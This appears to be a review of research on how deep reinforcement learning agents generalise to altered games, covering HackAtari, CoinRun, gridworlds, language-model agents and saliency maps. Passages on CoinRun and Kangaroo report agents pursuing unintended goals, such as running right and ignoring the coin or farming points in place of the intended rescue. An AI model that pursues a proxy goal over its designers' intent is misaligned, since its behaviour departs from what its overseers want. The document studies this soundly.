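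In the maze and two other gridworlds, PPO agents improved at first in both the training and the altered environments. As they settled on a preferred path, their return stayed high in training but fell in the altered environment, which resembles the slight harm from longer training in Amidar. DQN agents kept playing optimally in both environments when their replay store held 100,000 steps. They became worse in the altered maze when it held only the latest 10,000, because those steps came from nearly identical policies. Replacing 20% of PPO's actions with random ones also prevented the decline in the maze, but was not enough to do so in another gridworld.

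Witty and colleagues' agents also used experience replay and still failed. This is consistent with the gridworld results, because a replay buffer that covers much of a short gridworld run covers only a small part of a run of 50 million actions. Together, the results show that a DQN's success in a tiny environment doesn't guarantee success in a larger one.

The learning rule can also affect which variables an agent ignores. In one of the gridworlds, the agent has to collect a key before walking to a door. Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, calculates that even an agent moving at random has the key 83% of the time when it stands next to the door, and one that picks the best action 90% of the time has it 99.9% of the time. A policy-gradient method could scale its updates by the value of each action. Going right towards the door has a value of 1 with the key and 0 without it, so training strengthens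 the habit of going right and almost never corrects it. Most methods instead use the advantage, which is the value of an action minus the average value the agent expects in that situation. If the agent picks the best action 90% of the time and its representation contains only its position, the advantage of going right is 0.006 with the key and −0.994 without it, so each move right without the key changes the network far more than one with it.

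PPO agents trained on advantages did well in the altered versions of all three gridworlds, while agents trained on raw action values did poorly. Both groups used the same network and data-gathering procedure, so narrow experience alone does not determine what an agent ignores. The benefit of training on advantages disappeared when Suau rescaled them within each batch, as most PPO software does by default. Suau draws no conclusion about more complex environments.

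Larger experiments outside Amidar have given similar results. In *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023) used a version of agent swaps on 160 agents that control simulated robots. A "stranger", meaning another independently trained agent, first moves the robot, and then the agent under test takes over. The handover states come from the stranger's most successful runs, so at least one policy is known to cope with them, whereas some human starts in Amidar might be hopeless for any agent.

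In the Humanoid task, where a two-legged robot has to stay upright, PPO agents failed 3.9% of the time from states in their own runs and 81.6% of the time from states in other PPO agents' runs. For agents trained with soft actor-critic (SAC), which rewards varied behaviour, the corresponding rates were 0.9% and 38.0%. With a four-legged robot, which is harder to tip over, PPO agents failed from only about 3.5% of other PPO agents' states. Lan and colleagues observed that each Humanoid agent kept its balance in its own fixed posture. An agent that started from another agent's state had to get the robot back into a familiar posture, and usually could not.

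The SAC agents' value estimates gave some warning of failure. In Humanoid, with other SAC agents as the strangers, the estimates averaged about 590 in the agent's own states, 305 in the strangers' states where it went on to succeed, and 103 in those where it failed. The networks therefore detected a problem even when the agent could not respond to it adequately.

Lan and colleagues then changed the training so that episodes sometimes began from states the agent had visited earlier. In most settings this cut SAC's failure rate by more than a factor of three, without reducing ordinary performance or requiring more steps in the environment. Because the learning algorithm was otherwise the same, this is good evidence that narrow experience caused much of the failure. But a SAC agent trained the usual way still does not learn to balance in general, and its ordinary score does not reveal this.

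### From reachable to unreachable states

Starting from more varied states gives an agent practice in states it may later meet in a test, so improvement in those states is unsurprising. In Amidar, random openings also helped in states that no policy could have reached during training, and the reason for that is less obvious.

Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2023), in *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, compared generalisation to reachable and unreachable states in a gridworld of four rooms connected by doorways. They trained DQN agents from 40 starting states and varied how long the agents explored. For the reachable test, they changed only the agent's starting position and direction. For the unreachable test, they also changed the doorways to an arrangement that was absent from training and that the agent's actions could not produce. Longer exploration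 barely changed the training return but improved the return on both tests. Weltevrede and colleagues attribute the improvement on the unreachable test to better internal representations, but other changes in the network could also explain it.

*Explore-Go* offers an explanation. In its example, an agent starts at the end of one arm of a cross and has to move to the centre. The four training tasks start at different arms, and each has its own background colour. Along the best routes, the colour predicts the correct move, so an agent can succeed by learning which move goes with each colour. But the agent can also move between the ends of the arms, so if it trains on all the reachable states, it sees every colour at every arm and has to use its position instead. A PPO agent with ordinary training solved all four tasks but failed with a new background colour, which appeared in none of the reachable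 training states. An agent trained on all those states succeeded with the new colour.

The method, also called Explore-Go, is a more developed form of the random openings in Amidar. The agent explores for a random length of time at the start of each training episode and learns only from what follows. In *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2024) trained agents on 200 versions of the four-room task and tested them on 200 unreachable ones. The method improved the test performance of both DQN and PPO. It also helped in a first-person maze built on the video game Doom and in simulated robot tasks.

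Collecting more varied data alone was less effective. When Weltevrede and colleagues added random moves to DQN's replay buffer, test performance rose slightly, but the network's value estimates became less accurate. Continuous exploration covered more of the environment than Explore-Go but generalised worse, with larger value errors. The researchers suggest that an agent benefits most from additional states when it also learns correct values for them. They acknowledge that their experiments do not fully isolate this effect, and most of their tasks involve reaching a location.

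These unreachable tests are also milder than the altered Amidar boards. The same generator produced the training and test versions of the four rooms, so a shortcut that works in training may also work in the unreachable test, as going right does in CoinRun. To distinguish a shortcut from a general representation, the experimenter has to choose an unreachable state where the two lead to different actions.

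### How much extrapolation to expect

Taken literally, the extrapolation definition requires near-optimal play and accurate value estimates after every action in every valid state that training could not reach. One bad decision in any of these states is enough to fail, so even a skilled person would almost certainly fail. Failure therefore cannot by itself show that an agent lacks a general representation.

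*Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that some test tasks differ too much from the training task for any learning algorithm to bridge the gap, even with unlimited data. Its example is an agent that learns long division and then has to solve a complicated navigation task, for which nothing it has learned is relevant. Besides stating the range of changes, an evaluator therefore has to explain why training could have prepared the agent for them.

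Witty and colleagues used a much less demanding test than their definition implies. They averaged performance over small changes to familiar elements of the game and compared agents with one another. They also cite a 2017 system by Kansky and colleagues, which extrapolated well under similar conditions when given a suitable representation in advance, so the demand was not impossible for reinforcement learning in general. That result doesn't show whether a deep network can meet the demand from pixels, and the Amidar agent trained with random openings met it only partly.

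In special cases, mathematics can link the expected error to the distance between training and test. Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2025), in *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, consider a robot arm reaching for a target. The arm's shoulder sits at one of four points around the target during training, 90 degrees apart, and anywhere on the circle during testing. The best movement relative to the arm is the same in each case, so the agent needs to ignore the rotation. Their bound on the loss of return depends partly on

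κ = max over g in G of (min over b in B of ‖ψ(g) − ψ(b)‖),

where G contains all the rotations that can occur, B contains those in training, and ψ turns each rotation into a matrix. To find κ, one takes the test rotation that is farthest from any training rotation and measures that distance. For plain rotations of a flat surface, four training positions leave a worst gap of 45 degrees and give a κ of about 0.77. Eight positions halve the gap and reduce κ to about 0.39.

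The proof assumes infinitely wide networks and an exact symmetry, so it gives no usable number for Amidar, but it did suggest a practical method. Weltevrede and colleagues trained an agent, then trained several new networks to copy its policy on varied states from the training environments, and averaged the networks' outputs. The combined policy generalised significantly better than the original agent, including in experiments that did not meet the proof's assumptions. The original agent's poor generalisation in those experiments was therefore not an unavoidable result of its training environments.

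For most environments nobody has such a bound, so evaluators rely on sampling. *Certificate-Guided Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (2026) describes current practice as running agents in many unseen environments and counting their successes. It proposes training a separate network on expert demonstrations to produce certificates, as a more principled basis for comparing agents. A success count also depends on the mix of environments sampled. If 95 of 100 altered Amidar boards had an extra segment and five had a new starting position, an agent that failed every new starting position could still score 95%.

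## Simplified games and comparison with people

When an agent fails on an altered game, the alteration may simply have made the game harder. Witty and colleagues checked for this in Amidar by training a benchmark agent on each kind of altered board. Making the game easier takes less compute. In Freeway, for example, the player guides a chicken across ten lanes of traffic. If an agent plays this well but fails once every car has stopped, added difficulty can't be the reason. The agent must have relied on something that disappeared when the cars stopped moving.

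A harder variant of a game is a poor test of whether an agent has learned a general representation, because an agent that has one might still fail. Blüml and colleagues point out that most earlier robustness tests made tasks more complex in ways that people also struggle with. They call a change a simplification if people's scores stay the same or rise. Their definition includes changes that remove dangers and changes that should make no difference, such as new colours.

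### The opponent's paddle in Pong

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, discovered the Pong shortcut using agents whose decisions people can read. These agents receive a list of objects and their positions instead of pixels. They compute relations such as the distances between objects, and a small network uses these to choose an action. The researchers convert that network into a decision tree, which is a series of simple comparisons. In Pong, the tree compared the vertical positions of the two paddles and made little use of information about the ball.

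This worked because the opponent's paddle follows the ball so closely that their heights are more than 99% correlated. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the paddle the more reliable cue.

Delfosse and colleagues tested whether ordinary pixel-based agents did the same by making the opponent's paddle invisible but leaving it in play. Both kinds of agent fell to the level of random play, and the pixel-based agents could no longer catch the ball. An object-based agent retrained without the opponent in its inputs played well whether or not the opponent was visible, which suggests that good play does not require seeing the opponent.

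Blüml and colleagues used a version in which the opponent's paddle stays visible but freezes while the ball is moving towards the agent. DQN's score fell from 19 to −15 and PPO's from 18 to −15. A score of −15 means losing about 21 to 6. The score of IMPALA, an algorithm that learns from many copies of the game running in parallel, fell only from 9 to 6, so not every agent depends heavily on the shortcut.

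The evidence for the decision tree is direct, because anyone can read which heights it compares. For pixel-based agents, the shortcut is inferred from their failures, and hiding or freezing the paddle might disturb a network in other ways. Agents can also depend on the opponent for more than the ball's position. *Does DQN really learn?* (2022) describes a DQN agent that perfected a "kill shot" towards the top or bottom of the court, which the built-in opponent could not return. A sharper test of the shortcut would be to hold the opponent's paddle at a wrong height and check whether the agent moved its own paddle to match.

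### HackAtari

The frozen paddle is one of more than 224 variations of over 33 games in HackAtari, the software Blüml and colleagues built. The source code of Atari games is not public, so HackAtari changes the console's memory while a game runs. For the frozen paddle, the researchers found the memory cell that holds the ball's horizontal speed. Whenever the cell's value shows that the ball is moving towards the agent, HackAtari overwrites the opponent's height with its previous value.

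The main experiment tested PPO, IMPALA, DQN and three later versions of DQN on 17 games. The agents had trained only on the original games, for 200 million frames with sticky actions. The paper's full list has 32 variations, although it gives the number as 30 in one place.

To check that the changes did not make the games harder, Blüml and colleagues recruited people online to play 15 of the games, with one variation of each. Each person practised the original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, then played the altered version for 15. The paper gives the number of people in the analysis as 128 in some places and 134 in another, with at least eight per game. People's average scores rose in 13 games. They fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the change added police cars, and further in Ms. Pac-Man, where it altered the maze.

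The table gives average scores on the original and altered versions of seven games. The averages leave out the highest quarter and the lowest quarter of scores for each person or agent.

| Game and change | People | DQN | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent freezes | −15 → −12 | 19 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Freeway: all cars stopped | 18 → 36 | 27 → 0 | 33 → 35 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball turn red | 8 → 10 | 123 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
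| Frostbite: ice blocks aligned and still | 1,373 → 7,540 | 5,431 → 198 | 281 → 0 |
| Kangaroo: no dangers | 460 → 2,431 | 9,669 → 19 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Space Invaders: shields moved three pixels | 238 → 287 | 4,173 → 475 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 997 → 674 | 4,232 → 602 | 3,652 → 631 |

Measured relative to random play, IMPALA lost more than half its performance in 10 of the 15 games, and the other pixel-based agents generally did worse. Bowling is one of the ten under the paper's formula, although IMPALA's score there rose from 45 to 62. IMPALA scored below the reported score for random play in both versions of Bowling, so that result is little evidence either way.

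It is also unclear why IMPALA did better than the others. Blüml and colleagues suggest several features of its training as possible reasons, and its network is deeper than DQN's. According to the main text, PPO used DQN's type of network, but according to the appendix, it used IMPALA's. If the appendix is right, the network alone doesn't explain the difference, because PPO's score collapsed in many of the same games.

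The study shows that people kept whatever skill they had when the games were altered, while most agents lost most of theirs. The percentages don't show who played the altered games better. In Breakout, IMPALA lost three quarters of its score but still scored more than seven times as much as the average person. In Pong, people began at −15, where random play scores about −21, so they had little skill to lose.

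A game can also become safer without becoming easier to score in. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to her captive joey while monkeys attack her. Delfosse and colleagues found that agents tend to stay on the bottom floor and punch monkeys, because this earns more points than the rescue. The version without dangers removes the monkeys, which were the agent's main source of points. The agent scores almost zero in this version, which shows that it had not learned to reach the joey, but the original reward had given it little reason to learn this.

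Freeway and Frostbite are stronger evidence because the way to earn points stays the same and the obstacles or platforms stop moving. The colour change in Breakout is also good evidence. DQN's score fell from 123 to 4 although the ball moved exactly as before, so whatever the network used to track the ball or the paddle did not generalise to the new colour.

### Agents that receive objects instead of pixels

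If pixel-based agents fail because they do not learn to recognise objects, supplying the objects should help. Blüml and colleagues tested several object-centred agents, some of which received images with the background removed and others lists of objects and their positions. Changes of colour had little effect on most of them. In Boxing, PPO fell from 99 to −1 when the boxer it controlled turned red, while a version that received only the outlines of objects scored 96 before and after the change. The engineers had built this robustness into the input, so it is not evidence that the network had learned to ignore colour.

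Changes to how the games work were harder for these agents. The decision-tree agents lost less than 30% of their performance in 9 of the 15 games, much better than ordinary PPO, but they still did badly in several others. When all the cars in Freeway were stopped, the score of the agent that saw outlines fell from 33 to 0. Its input contained the positions of the chicken and every car, so the failure must come from how the agent used that information.

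Some of the pixel-based agents may have failed in the same way. As in Amidar, their scores alone can't settle this.

### Keeping the skill and changing the goal

An agent can also fail while playing skilfully. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained PPO agents on CoinRun levels with the coin in its usual place at the far right, then tested them with the coin moved. The agents still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end, generally ignoring the coin. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new environment but pursues something other than the intended goal. They contrast it with capability failure, in which the agent no longer does anything sensible.

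Their formal definition compares two explanations of the path τ that an agent takes. Let p_agt(τ) be the probability of the path if the agent is pursuing some goal, averaged over possible goals, and let p_dev(τ) be its probability under policies that need not pursue any goal. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the reward is low but, on average,

p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ).

Langosco and colleagues calculated these quantities in a small gridworld. An agent that kept going to the goal's old position after the goal had moved had a 0.9999 probability of pursuing a goal. The probability was 0.07 for an agent that had memorised a route and got stuck from a new starting point. The calculation soon becomes impractical in larger environments, so the conclusion about CoinRun is based on observing the agents' behaviour.

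A count of successes can hide the problem, because an agent that runs to the right will hit some coins by accident. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard trained agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, while a baseline agent collected it in 55.50%. The trained agent's small advantage may have come from avoiding monsters and lava.

"Go right" fits the training levels, but so do other rules, such as going to the wall at the end. Langosco and colleagues tested this by letting the agent pass through the wall. It reached the wall 114 times and carried on through it every time. A separate part of the agent, which estimates value during training but does not choose actions, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and these did not discernibly change when a coin was present. So the part that chooses actions and the part that estimates value had learned to rely on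 different cues, neither of which was the coin.

In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents learned to collect coins anywhere in a level after training with coins spread over the rightmost 20%. Agents needed more variety in a maze where they had to find cheese. They kept heading for the upper right corner until the cheese could appear in quite a large region during training.

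An agent that ignores the coin may still have learned something general about obstacles. A claim about what an agent has learned should name the variable, because an agent may generalise well to changes in one variable and badly to changes in another.

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied which goals agents adopt when the training goal is absent. They trained 108 agents in small mazes to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Most of the agents then trained on another object. The researchers tested each agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, placing both objects in a maze and recording which one the agent reached first. Some objects had a colour or shape that no agent had met in training.

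The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and modelled the probability that the agent chooses A over B as

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score(A) − score(B))).

If two objects have equal scores, the agent has a 50% probability of choosing either one, and a lead of 2 raises the probability for the higher-scoring object to about 88%. The scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. Training did not require this consistency, since each agent had only had one rewarded object in a maze.

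The agent also kept goals from the first stage of training after the second, even when the later goal had a different shape and colour. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent valued that feature more and learned less about the new feature. Brown and Young predicted many of these preferences with a simple model of the training history, in which a few variables change in the direction that increases reward.

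Shape usually influenced these agents more than colour. Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite in agents trained to reach a yellow line in a maze. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, those agents went for the gem 89% of the time. It is therefore risky to guess from one experiment which feature an agent will rely on in another, although both results come from simple mazes.

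### Is the comparison fair?

One objection is that training often does not distinguish the intended rule from others. On the usual CoinRun levels, Langosco and colleagues say, an agent can learn to get the coin instead of going right only if its learning algorithm happens to favour that goal. This is a good reason not to attribute the failure to the network or conclude that it could never learn about coins, and the 2% result shows that it could. But the question is what the agent did learn, and the ambiguity of its training makes it less credible that it learned about coins.

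People also have a lifetime of experience with things like balls, roads and traffic, whereas a network starts with random weights and learns only from the game. The HackAtari study therefore cannot show that people learn better than networks from the same data. Its main purpose is to measure difficulty, and the source of people's abilities matters less for that.

The study has weaknesses even as a measure of difficulty. Everyone played the altered game last, so practice may explain some of the improvement. People could also learn during their 15 minutes with the new version, while the agents' weights stayed fixed. The instructions may also have helped, since a sample page for Freeway told players that all the cars had stopped. Practice and instructions might account for small gains like the one in Breakout, but they are less likely to explain why scores doubled in Freeway, where stopped cars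 are easier for anyone to avoid.

*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) raises a more general objection. Competence is what a system knows, and performance is what it does when it has to use that knowledge. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at objects that seem to float, which suggests that they expect objects to fall. Poor control of their hands may hide what they know. Sometimes a fairer test instead confirms that a difference in performance reflects a difference in competence. Chimpanzees cannot produce English speech sounds, so researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim, but he still did not learn its grammar.

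Firestone recommends giving machines human-like limits, giving people machine-like limits, or adapting the task to each. For HackAtari, an experimenter could withhold the description of the change from the human players and count only each person's first game, or could briefly train the agents further on the altered game. If an agent recovered much faster than an untrained network could learn the game, it would probably have kept something useful that its first scores did not reflect.

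This objection only partly defends the agents. Poor motor control can't explain a Pong network's failure when the opponent's paddle freezes, because the same joystick moves still work. If the network tracks the ball internally but a later layer relies on the opponent's paddle, it has some of the competence but doesn't use it to choose its moves. Failure in the altered game then refutes the claim that the agent plays well because it tracks the ball, but leaves open whether its activations encode the ball's position.

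Comparisons can also overrate people. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns of anthropofabulation, a bias in which other systems are judged against an inflated idea of human ability. Blüml and colleagues partly avoided this by measuring how ordinary people played. They found that people were often mediocre at the games and did worse in a new Ms. Pac-Man maze. The agents' losses in that game were larger, but networks are not alone in failing to transfer every skill.

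### Language-model agents in unfamiliar games

The agents tested on altered Atari games, CoinRun and small mazes learned from scratch, usually on a single game. Their results don't directly apply to the language-model agents of 2026, which have learned from enormous amounts of text and can work out new rules during play without changing their weights.

Researchers have mostly tested these agents on unfamiliar games. *AI GameStore* (February 2026) compared models with people on 100 games. The models scored near zero on 30–40% of the games. On most of the others, they reached 10–30% of the median person's score, and they took 12 to 18 times as long as people to play.

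By August, the strongest models could do well in some games with hidden rules. *DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 70 text-based games in which the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. Claude Opus 5 won 50, while the weakest model won one. At least one person beat each game on a first attempt, but this standard is generous to people because it combines the best results of many players. Combining the models' results in the same way gives 57 wins.

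Battleday and colleagues also separated discovering the rules from using them. Gemini 3.1 Pro won 18 of 70 games without help and 69 when given a short description of the rules with no advice on strategy. Its failures therefore came mainly from not finding out how the games worked. Firestone asks for this kind of distinction, which can't be seen from the first score alone.

The way a game is presented also affects how well a model plays it. ARC-AGI-3 uses abstract games without written instructions and shows them as two-dimensional grids. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes it as a more direct test of learning unfamiliar rules. Battleday and colleagues turned five of these games into text, and Gemini beat all five in about as many steps as people took. One agent built on Opus 5 had already scored 95.5% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, but it did no better than Opus 5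 on its own on the hardest games in DiG-bench.

These results are impressive, but they measure something different from HackAtari. A model playing a game for the first time cannot yet have learned a shortcut specific to that game. A closer equivalent would let the model master a game, make an unannounced change to one rule or cue, and measure whether the model adjusts its play or keeps playing as before.

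## Saliency maps and the stories told from them

When an agent fails in an altered game, it must have relied on something that changed, but its score often doesn't show what. A saliency map can suggest an answer by marking the parts of the input to which the network's output is most sensitive. Researchers usually lay the map over the game screen as a coloured glow. A Pong agent may depend on the opponent's paddle even if its map highlights the ball as it moves its own paddle, so the map alone doesn't show that the agent is tracking the ball.

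### How to compute a map

Gradient maps are the simplest kind of saliency map. They show, for each pixel, the derivative of the network's output with respect to the pixel's value, which measures how much the output would change if the pixel became very slightly brighter. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, found these maps hard to interpret, partly because the small changes they describe may have no physical meaning in the game.

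They blurred parts of the screen instead. Their program takes a small region around a point (i, j) and replaces it with a blurred copy that fades into its surroundings. It then feeds the original image I and the altered image I′ to the network and compares the results:

S(i, j) = ½ ‖u(I) − u(I′)‖²,

where u lists the numbers, one per action, from which the network computes its action probabilities. The program repeats this at every fifth pixel. Blurring the ball in Pong makes its location less certain, so a high S there suggests that the policy depends on this information. A second map shows the effect of the same blurring on the network's value estimate.

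Object masking removes a whole object. A program searches the screen for known shapes, paints one over with the background colour and records how far the estimated value of the chosen action falls. Attention maps display the weights that a layer in the network gives to each region of the image before passing it on, so they require a network with such a layer.

None of these methods changes the game's underlying state. When a program blurs the ball, the console's memory still holds the ball's exact position, and the network receives an image the game would never draw. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, point out that the network's response to such an image may not be well defined. Gradients measure the effect of tiny changes to pixels, and attention maps involve no change at all. Masking can come closer to imitating a change in the game's state, because a screen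 with one enemy painted out may look like a screen from a game with one fewer enemy.

### Forty-six claims

Greydanus and colleagues used their maps to explain how strong agents played. In Breakout, the value map showed little activity until the far left of the brick wall became salient, and that area stayed salient for the next 70 frames. They concluded that the agent takes only a single frame to enter or leave a "tunneling mode". In Pong, the map highlighted the agent's own paddle and almost nothing else, not even the ball, while the agent prepared a winning shot. They inferred that the agent had learned a precise series of actions and overfitted to its opponent.

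The Pong map has another possible explanation. The network had a memory, and the program blurred only the latest frame, so the network could have worked out the ball's position from earlier frames. In that case, the ball would matter a great deal without being salient.

Atrey and colleagues surveyed how researchers drew conclusions like these. Among 90 papers, they found 11 that used saliency maps as evidence about agents' behaviour, making 46 claims in total. In all 46, the researchers treated the salient area as the agent's focus, and in 40 they also proposed an explanation of what the agent was doing. Only three of the claims came with a further experiment. Atrey and colleagues were looking for papers that explained behaviour, so the number of explanations is unsurprising, but the lack of experiments is striking.

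In one of the three experiments, researchers suspected that an agent steering a submarine in Seaquest had not learned to surface when its oxygen ran low. They watched more games and found that it mostly died of suffocation. The other two experiments came from a single paper. In the first, researchers placed an extra pellet beside a Ms. Pac-Man agent's usual route, and the agent did not eat it. In the second, they inverted the triangular formation of enemies in Space Invaders, and the agent kept shooting from the left and failed to clear them.

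Other claims were hard to test. One paper said that a Seaquest agent shot at a diver because it had mistaken the diver for an enemy. Atrey and colleagues ask what observation could prove this explanation false. An agent that had learned to shoot at anything in its path would behave the same way.

### A template for claims that can fail

To make such claims testable, Atrey and colleagues propose a standard form:

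{concepts} are salient ⟹ the agent has learned {representation}, resulting in {behaviour}.

One claim in the survey concerned another Seaquest agent, whose attention weights concentrated on the oxygen bar as it ran low, after which the submarine rose. In the template, the claim is that the oxygen bar is salient, so the agent has learned to recognise low oxygen, resulting in a return to the surface. Experimenters could test this by changing the oxygen level. If the claim is right, the agent should surface again at once when they nearly empty the tank just after the submarine has filled it, and stay down when they fill the tank just before the submarine usually rises. An agent that had only learned to surface at regular intervals would do neither.

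The kind of intervention also matters, and Atrey and colleagues distinguish three. A distortion, such as blurring, changes the pixels but not the game state. A semantics-preserving intervention changes the game state but keeps the concept in the claim intact. For example, moving the submarine sideways doesn't change its oxygen level, so a low oxygen bar should still be salient and the agent should still surface. A "fat-hand" intervention changes the concept by accident. If an experimenter moved the submarine to the surface to study the effect of its position, its oxygen would also refill, and the experimenter couldn't tell which change had affected the agent.

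### Moving the tunnel in Breakout

Atrey and colleagues tested three of their own claims with Toybox, a set of reimplemented Atari games whose state experimenters can change directly. They trained their agents with A2C, a policy-gradient method, and computed saliency maps using gradients, blurring and masking.

The first and best-known claim was that agents playing Breakout aim at tunnels. Researchers had often described agents this way since DQN learned to dig through the side of the wall. In the template, the salience of the bricks is taken to show that the agent has learned to identify a partly finished tunnel, and so moves the paddle to send the ball towards it. The A2C agent's saliency map seemed to support this, because it strongly highlighted the area around the gap in the bricks.

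If high saliency on the tunnel meant that the agent recognised tunnels, it should have followed the tunnel to a new place. The researchers first mirrored the brick pattern, which moved the tunnel to the other side, and the saliency pattern changed. The tunnel's position relative to the ball and paddle might have mattered, so they mirrored those too, but the original pattern did not return. They then shifted the bricks sideways by various distances. Saliency on the tunnel grew stronger as the tunnel moved right and weaker as it moved left. Moving the ball and paddle to the far left along with the bricks did not restore the saliency.

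The tunnel's saliency therefore depended heavily on its location. During ordinary play, the agent's tunnel appears in a particular place, so an observer can't separate the effect of the tunnel from that of its location. The result counts against the agent having a general representation of tunnels, but is compatible with it having a local rule for one part of the wall.

The test measured how the map changed, but not whether the agent sent the ball into the relocated tunnel. It therefore shows that the original map was poor evidence for the claim about aiming, but doesn't show that the agent could not aim. Atrey and colleagues also say that their choice of agent was arbitrary, so the result doesn't establish how DQN played in 2015.

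### The score and the enemies in Amidar

In Amidar, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's own figure. Because the game is deterministic, the agent might have been using the score as a kind of clock, to look up which move came next. Atrey and colleagues tested this by changing the number on the screen in four ways:

- resetting it to zero every 5 to 20 steps;
- replacing it with a random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps;
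- fixing it at one value for the whole game;
- starting it at 3,000 and making it fall at every step.

They tracked the first 1,000 steps of play and averaged the results over 50 samples. All four changes altered the agent's reward, usually because the agent died early. Yet the saliency of the score varied over time in almost the same way as in the ordinary game.

The map correctly marked the score as salient, since the agent did depend on it. But the map looked much the same whether the agent played well or badly, so it could not show how the agent used the score. With masking maps, the correlation between the change in saliency and the change in reward ranged from 0.04 to 0.27. The paper's main text describes all but one of these correlations as statistically insignificant, while its appendix reports very small p-values for three of the four. The discrepancy hardly affects the conclusion,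 since even a correlation of 0.27 accounts for less than 8% of the variation.

The last claim came from watching the maps during play. Enemies close to the player seemed more salient, which suggested that the agent had learned to notice and avoid them. The researchers recorded each enemy's distance and saliency over 1,000 frames, then moved the salient enemies nearer to the player or farther away. With masking maps, moving the enemies had no detectable effect on their saliency. The correlations with distance were between −0.06 and 0.04.

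The blurring maps show why the intervention was necessary. During ordinary play, all five enemies were slightly more salient when they were nearer, with correlations between distance and salience ranging from −0.19 to −0.32. When the researchers moved the enemies, only one correlation remained statistically significant, at −0.13. Most of the original pattern must have come from something else that varied with distance, such as the enemy's place in the maze. The agent may still have had a way of avoiding enemies, but the maps were not evidence of it.

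### What the maps respond to

A map can also look convincing because it highlights whatever stands out in the picture. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers to tell cats from dogs. In one training set, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In another, it appeared on half of each, so it did not help distinguish them. A third set had no watermarks.

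The first group of classifiers did learn the shortcut. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, their performance fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark became equally common on cats and dogs. A good map should have revealed this difference between the classifiers, but five popular methods gave the watermarked area about twice the average importance in all three groups, including the classifiers that had never seen a watermark in training. The presence of a watermark in the test picture explained 45–67% of the variation in that area's importance, while whether the watermark had been informative or uninformative in training explained only 2–3%.

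Clark and colleagues suggest that Atari maps may have the same problem, because the important objects in these games often contrast sharply with a plain background. They did not test game-playing agents or methods that use blurring or object masking. Huber, Limmer and André found that those methods have their own weaknesses when applied to DQN agents in four games (*Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, 2021).

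Huber and colleagues replaced each network's trained weights with random ones, one layer at a time, starting with the output layer. If a map reflects what the network has learned, this should change it a lot. Maps from Greydanus and colleagues' blurring method changed little when the output layer was randomized, even though this layer most directly influences the agent's choice. This happened because the method's formula adds up changes in the outputs for all actions. Counting only the chosen action made the maps depend much more on the trained weights.

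Another test started with a fully obscured screen and uncovered the pixels in order of saliency. If a map is accurate, the network's original output should return quickly. No method did best in every version of the test, and in one version random maps beat all five methods in Frostbite and Space Invaders. Changing how the methods obscured pixels improved some results but made others worse. Because these tests leave the game state unchanged, they assess whether a map reflects the network's sensitivity to pixels, but not what the map implies about the game.

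### Maps as a source of hypotheses

Saliency maps can still draw attention to something that nobody had thought to test. Greydanus and colleagues demonstrated this by adding a row of on-screen "hint pixels" that revealed which move an expert agent would probably make, then training networks to copy the expert. For a control group, the hint pixels had random values. The two groups played indistinguishably, but the maps showed that only the first group depended on the hints.

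This comparison partly answers the worry about watermarks. Both groups of agents had hint pixels on the screen, so the difference between their maps must reflect something they had learned. The maps also helped non-experts judge the agents. Of 31 students who watched the two kinds of agent play Breakout, 35.5% correctly picked the control agent as more robust before seeing the maps, and 58.1% did afterward.

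The researchers knew about the planted shortcut in advance, but maps can help without such knowledge. In Ms. Pac-Man, the maps of some partly trained agents highlighted corridors but not ghosts. This led Greydanus and colleagues to examine the reward, and they noticed that the agent received zero reward rather than a penalty when a ghost caught it. The maps didn't prove that the missing penalty caused the poor play, but they pointed to a problem that an experimenter could investigate, for instance by adding a penalty and retraining.

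### Later methods and a defence

One line of work tries to make the maps more specific. Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, observed that removing a chess queen can change the value of every move, so the queen appears salient even if it has nothing to do with the move in question. Their method, SARFA, combines two quantities:

S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp).

Here Δp is how far the chosen move's value falls relative to the other moves, and K is close to 1 when the other moves keep their values relative to one another. Saliency is high only if both are high. Chess players solved 72% of puzzles with SARFA's maps, 57% with no map and 41% with maps from Greydanus and colleagues' method. Removing a chess piece changes the state of the game, but for Atari, Puri and colleagues altered pixels. They gave only example pictures for Atari and ran no test on changed game states.

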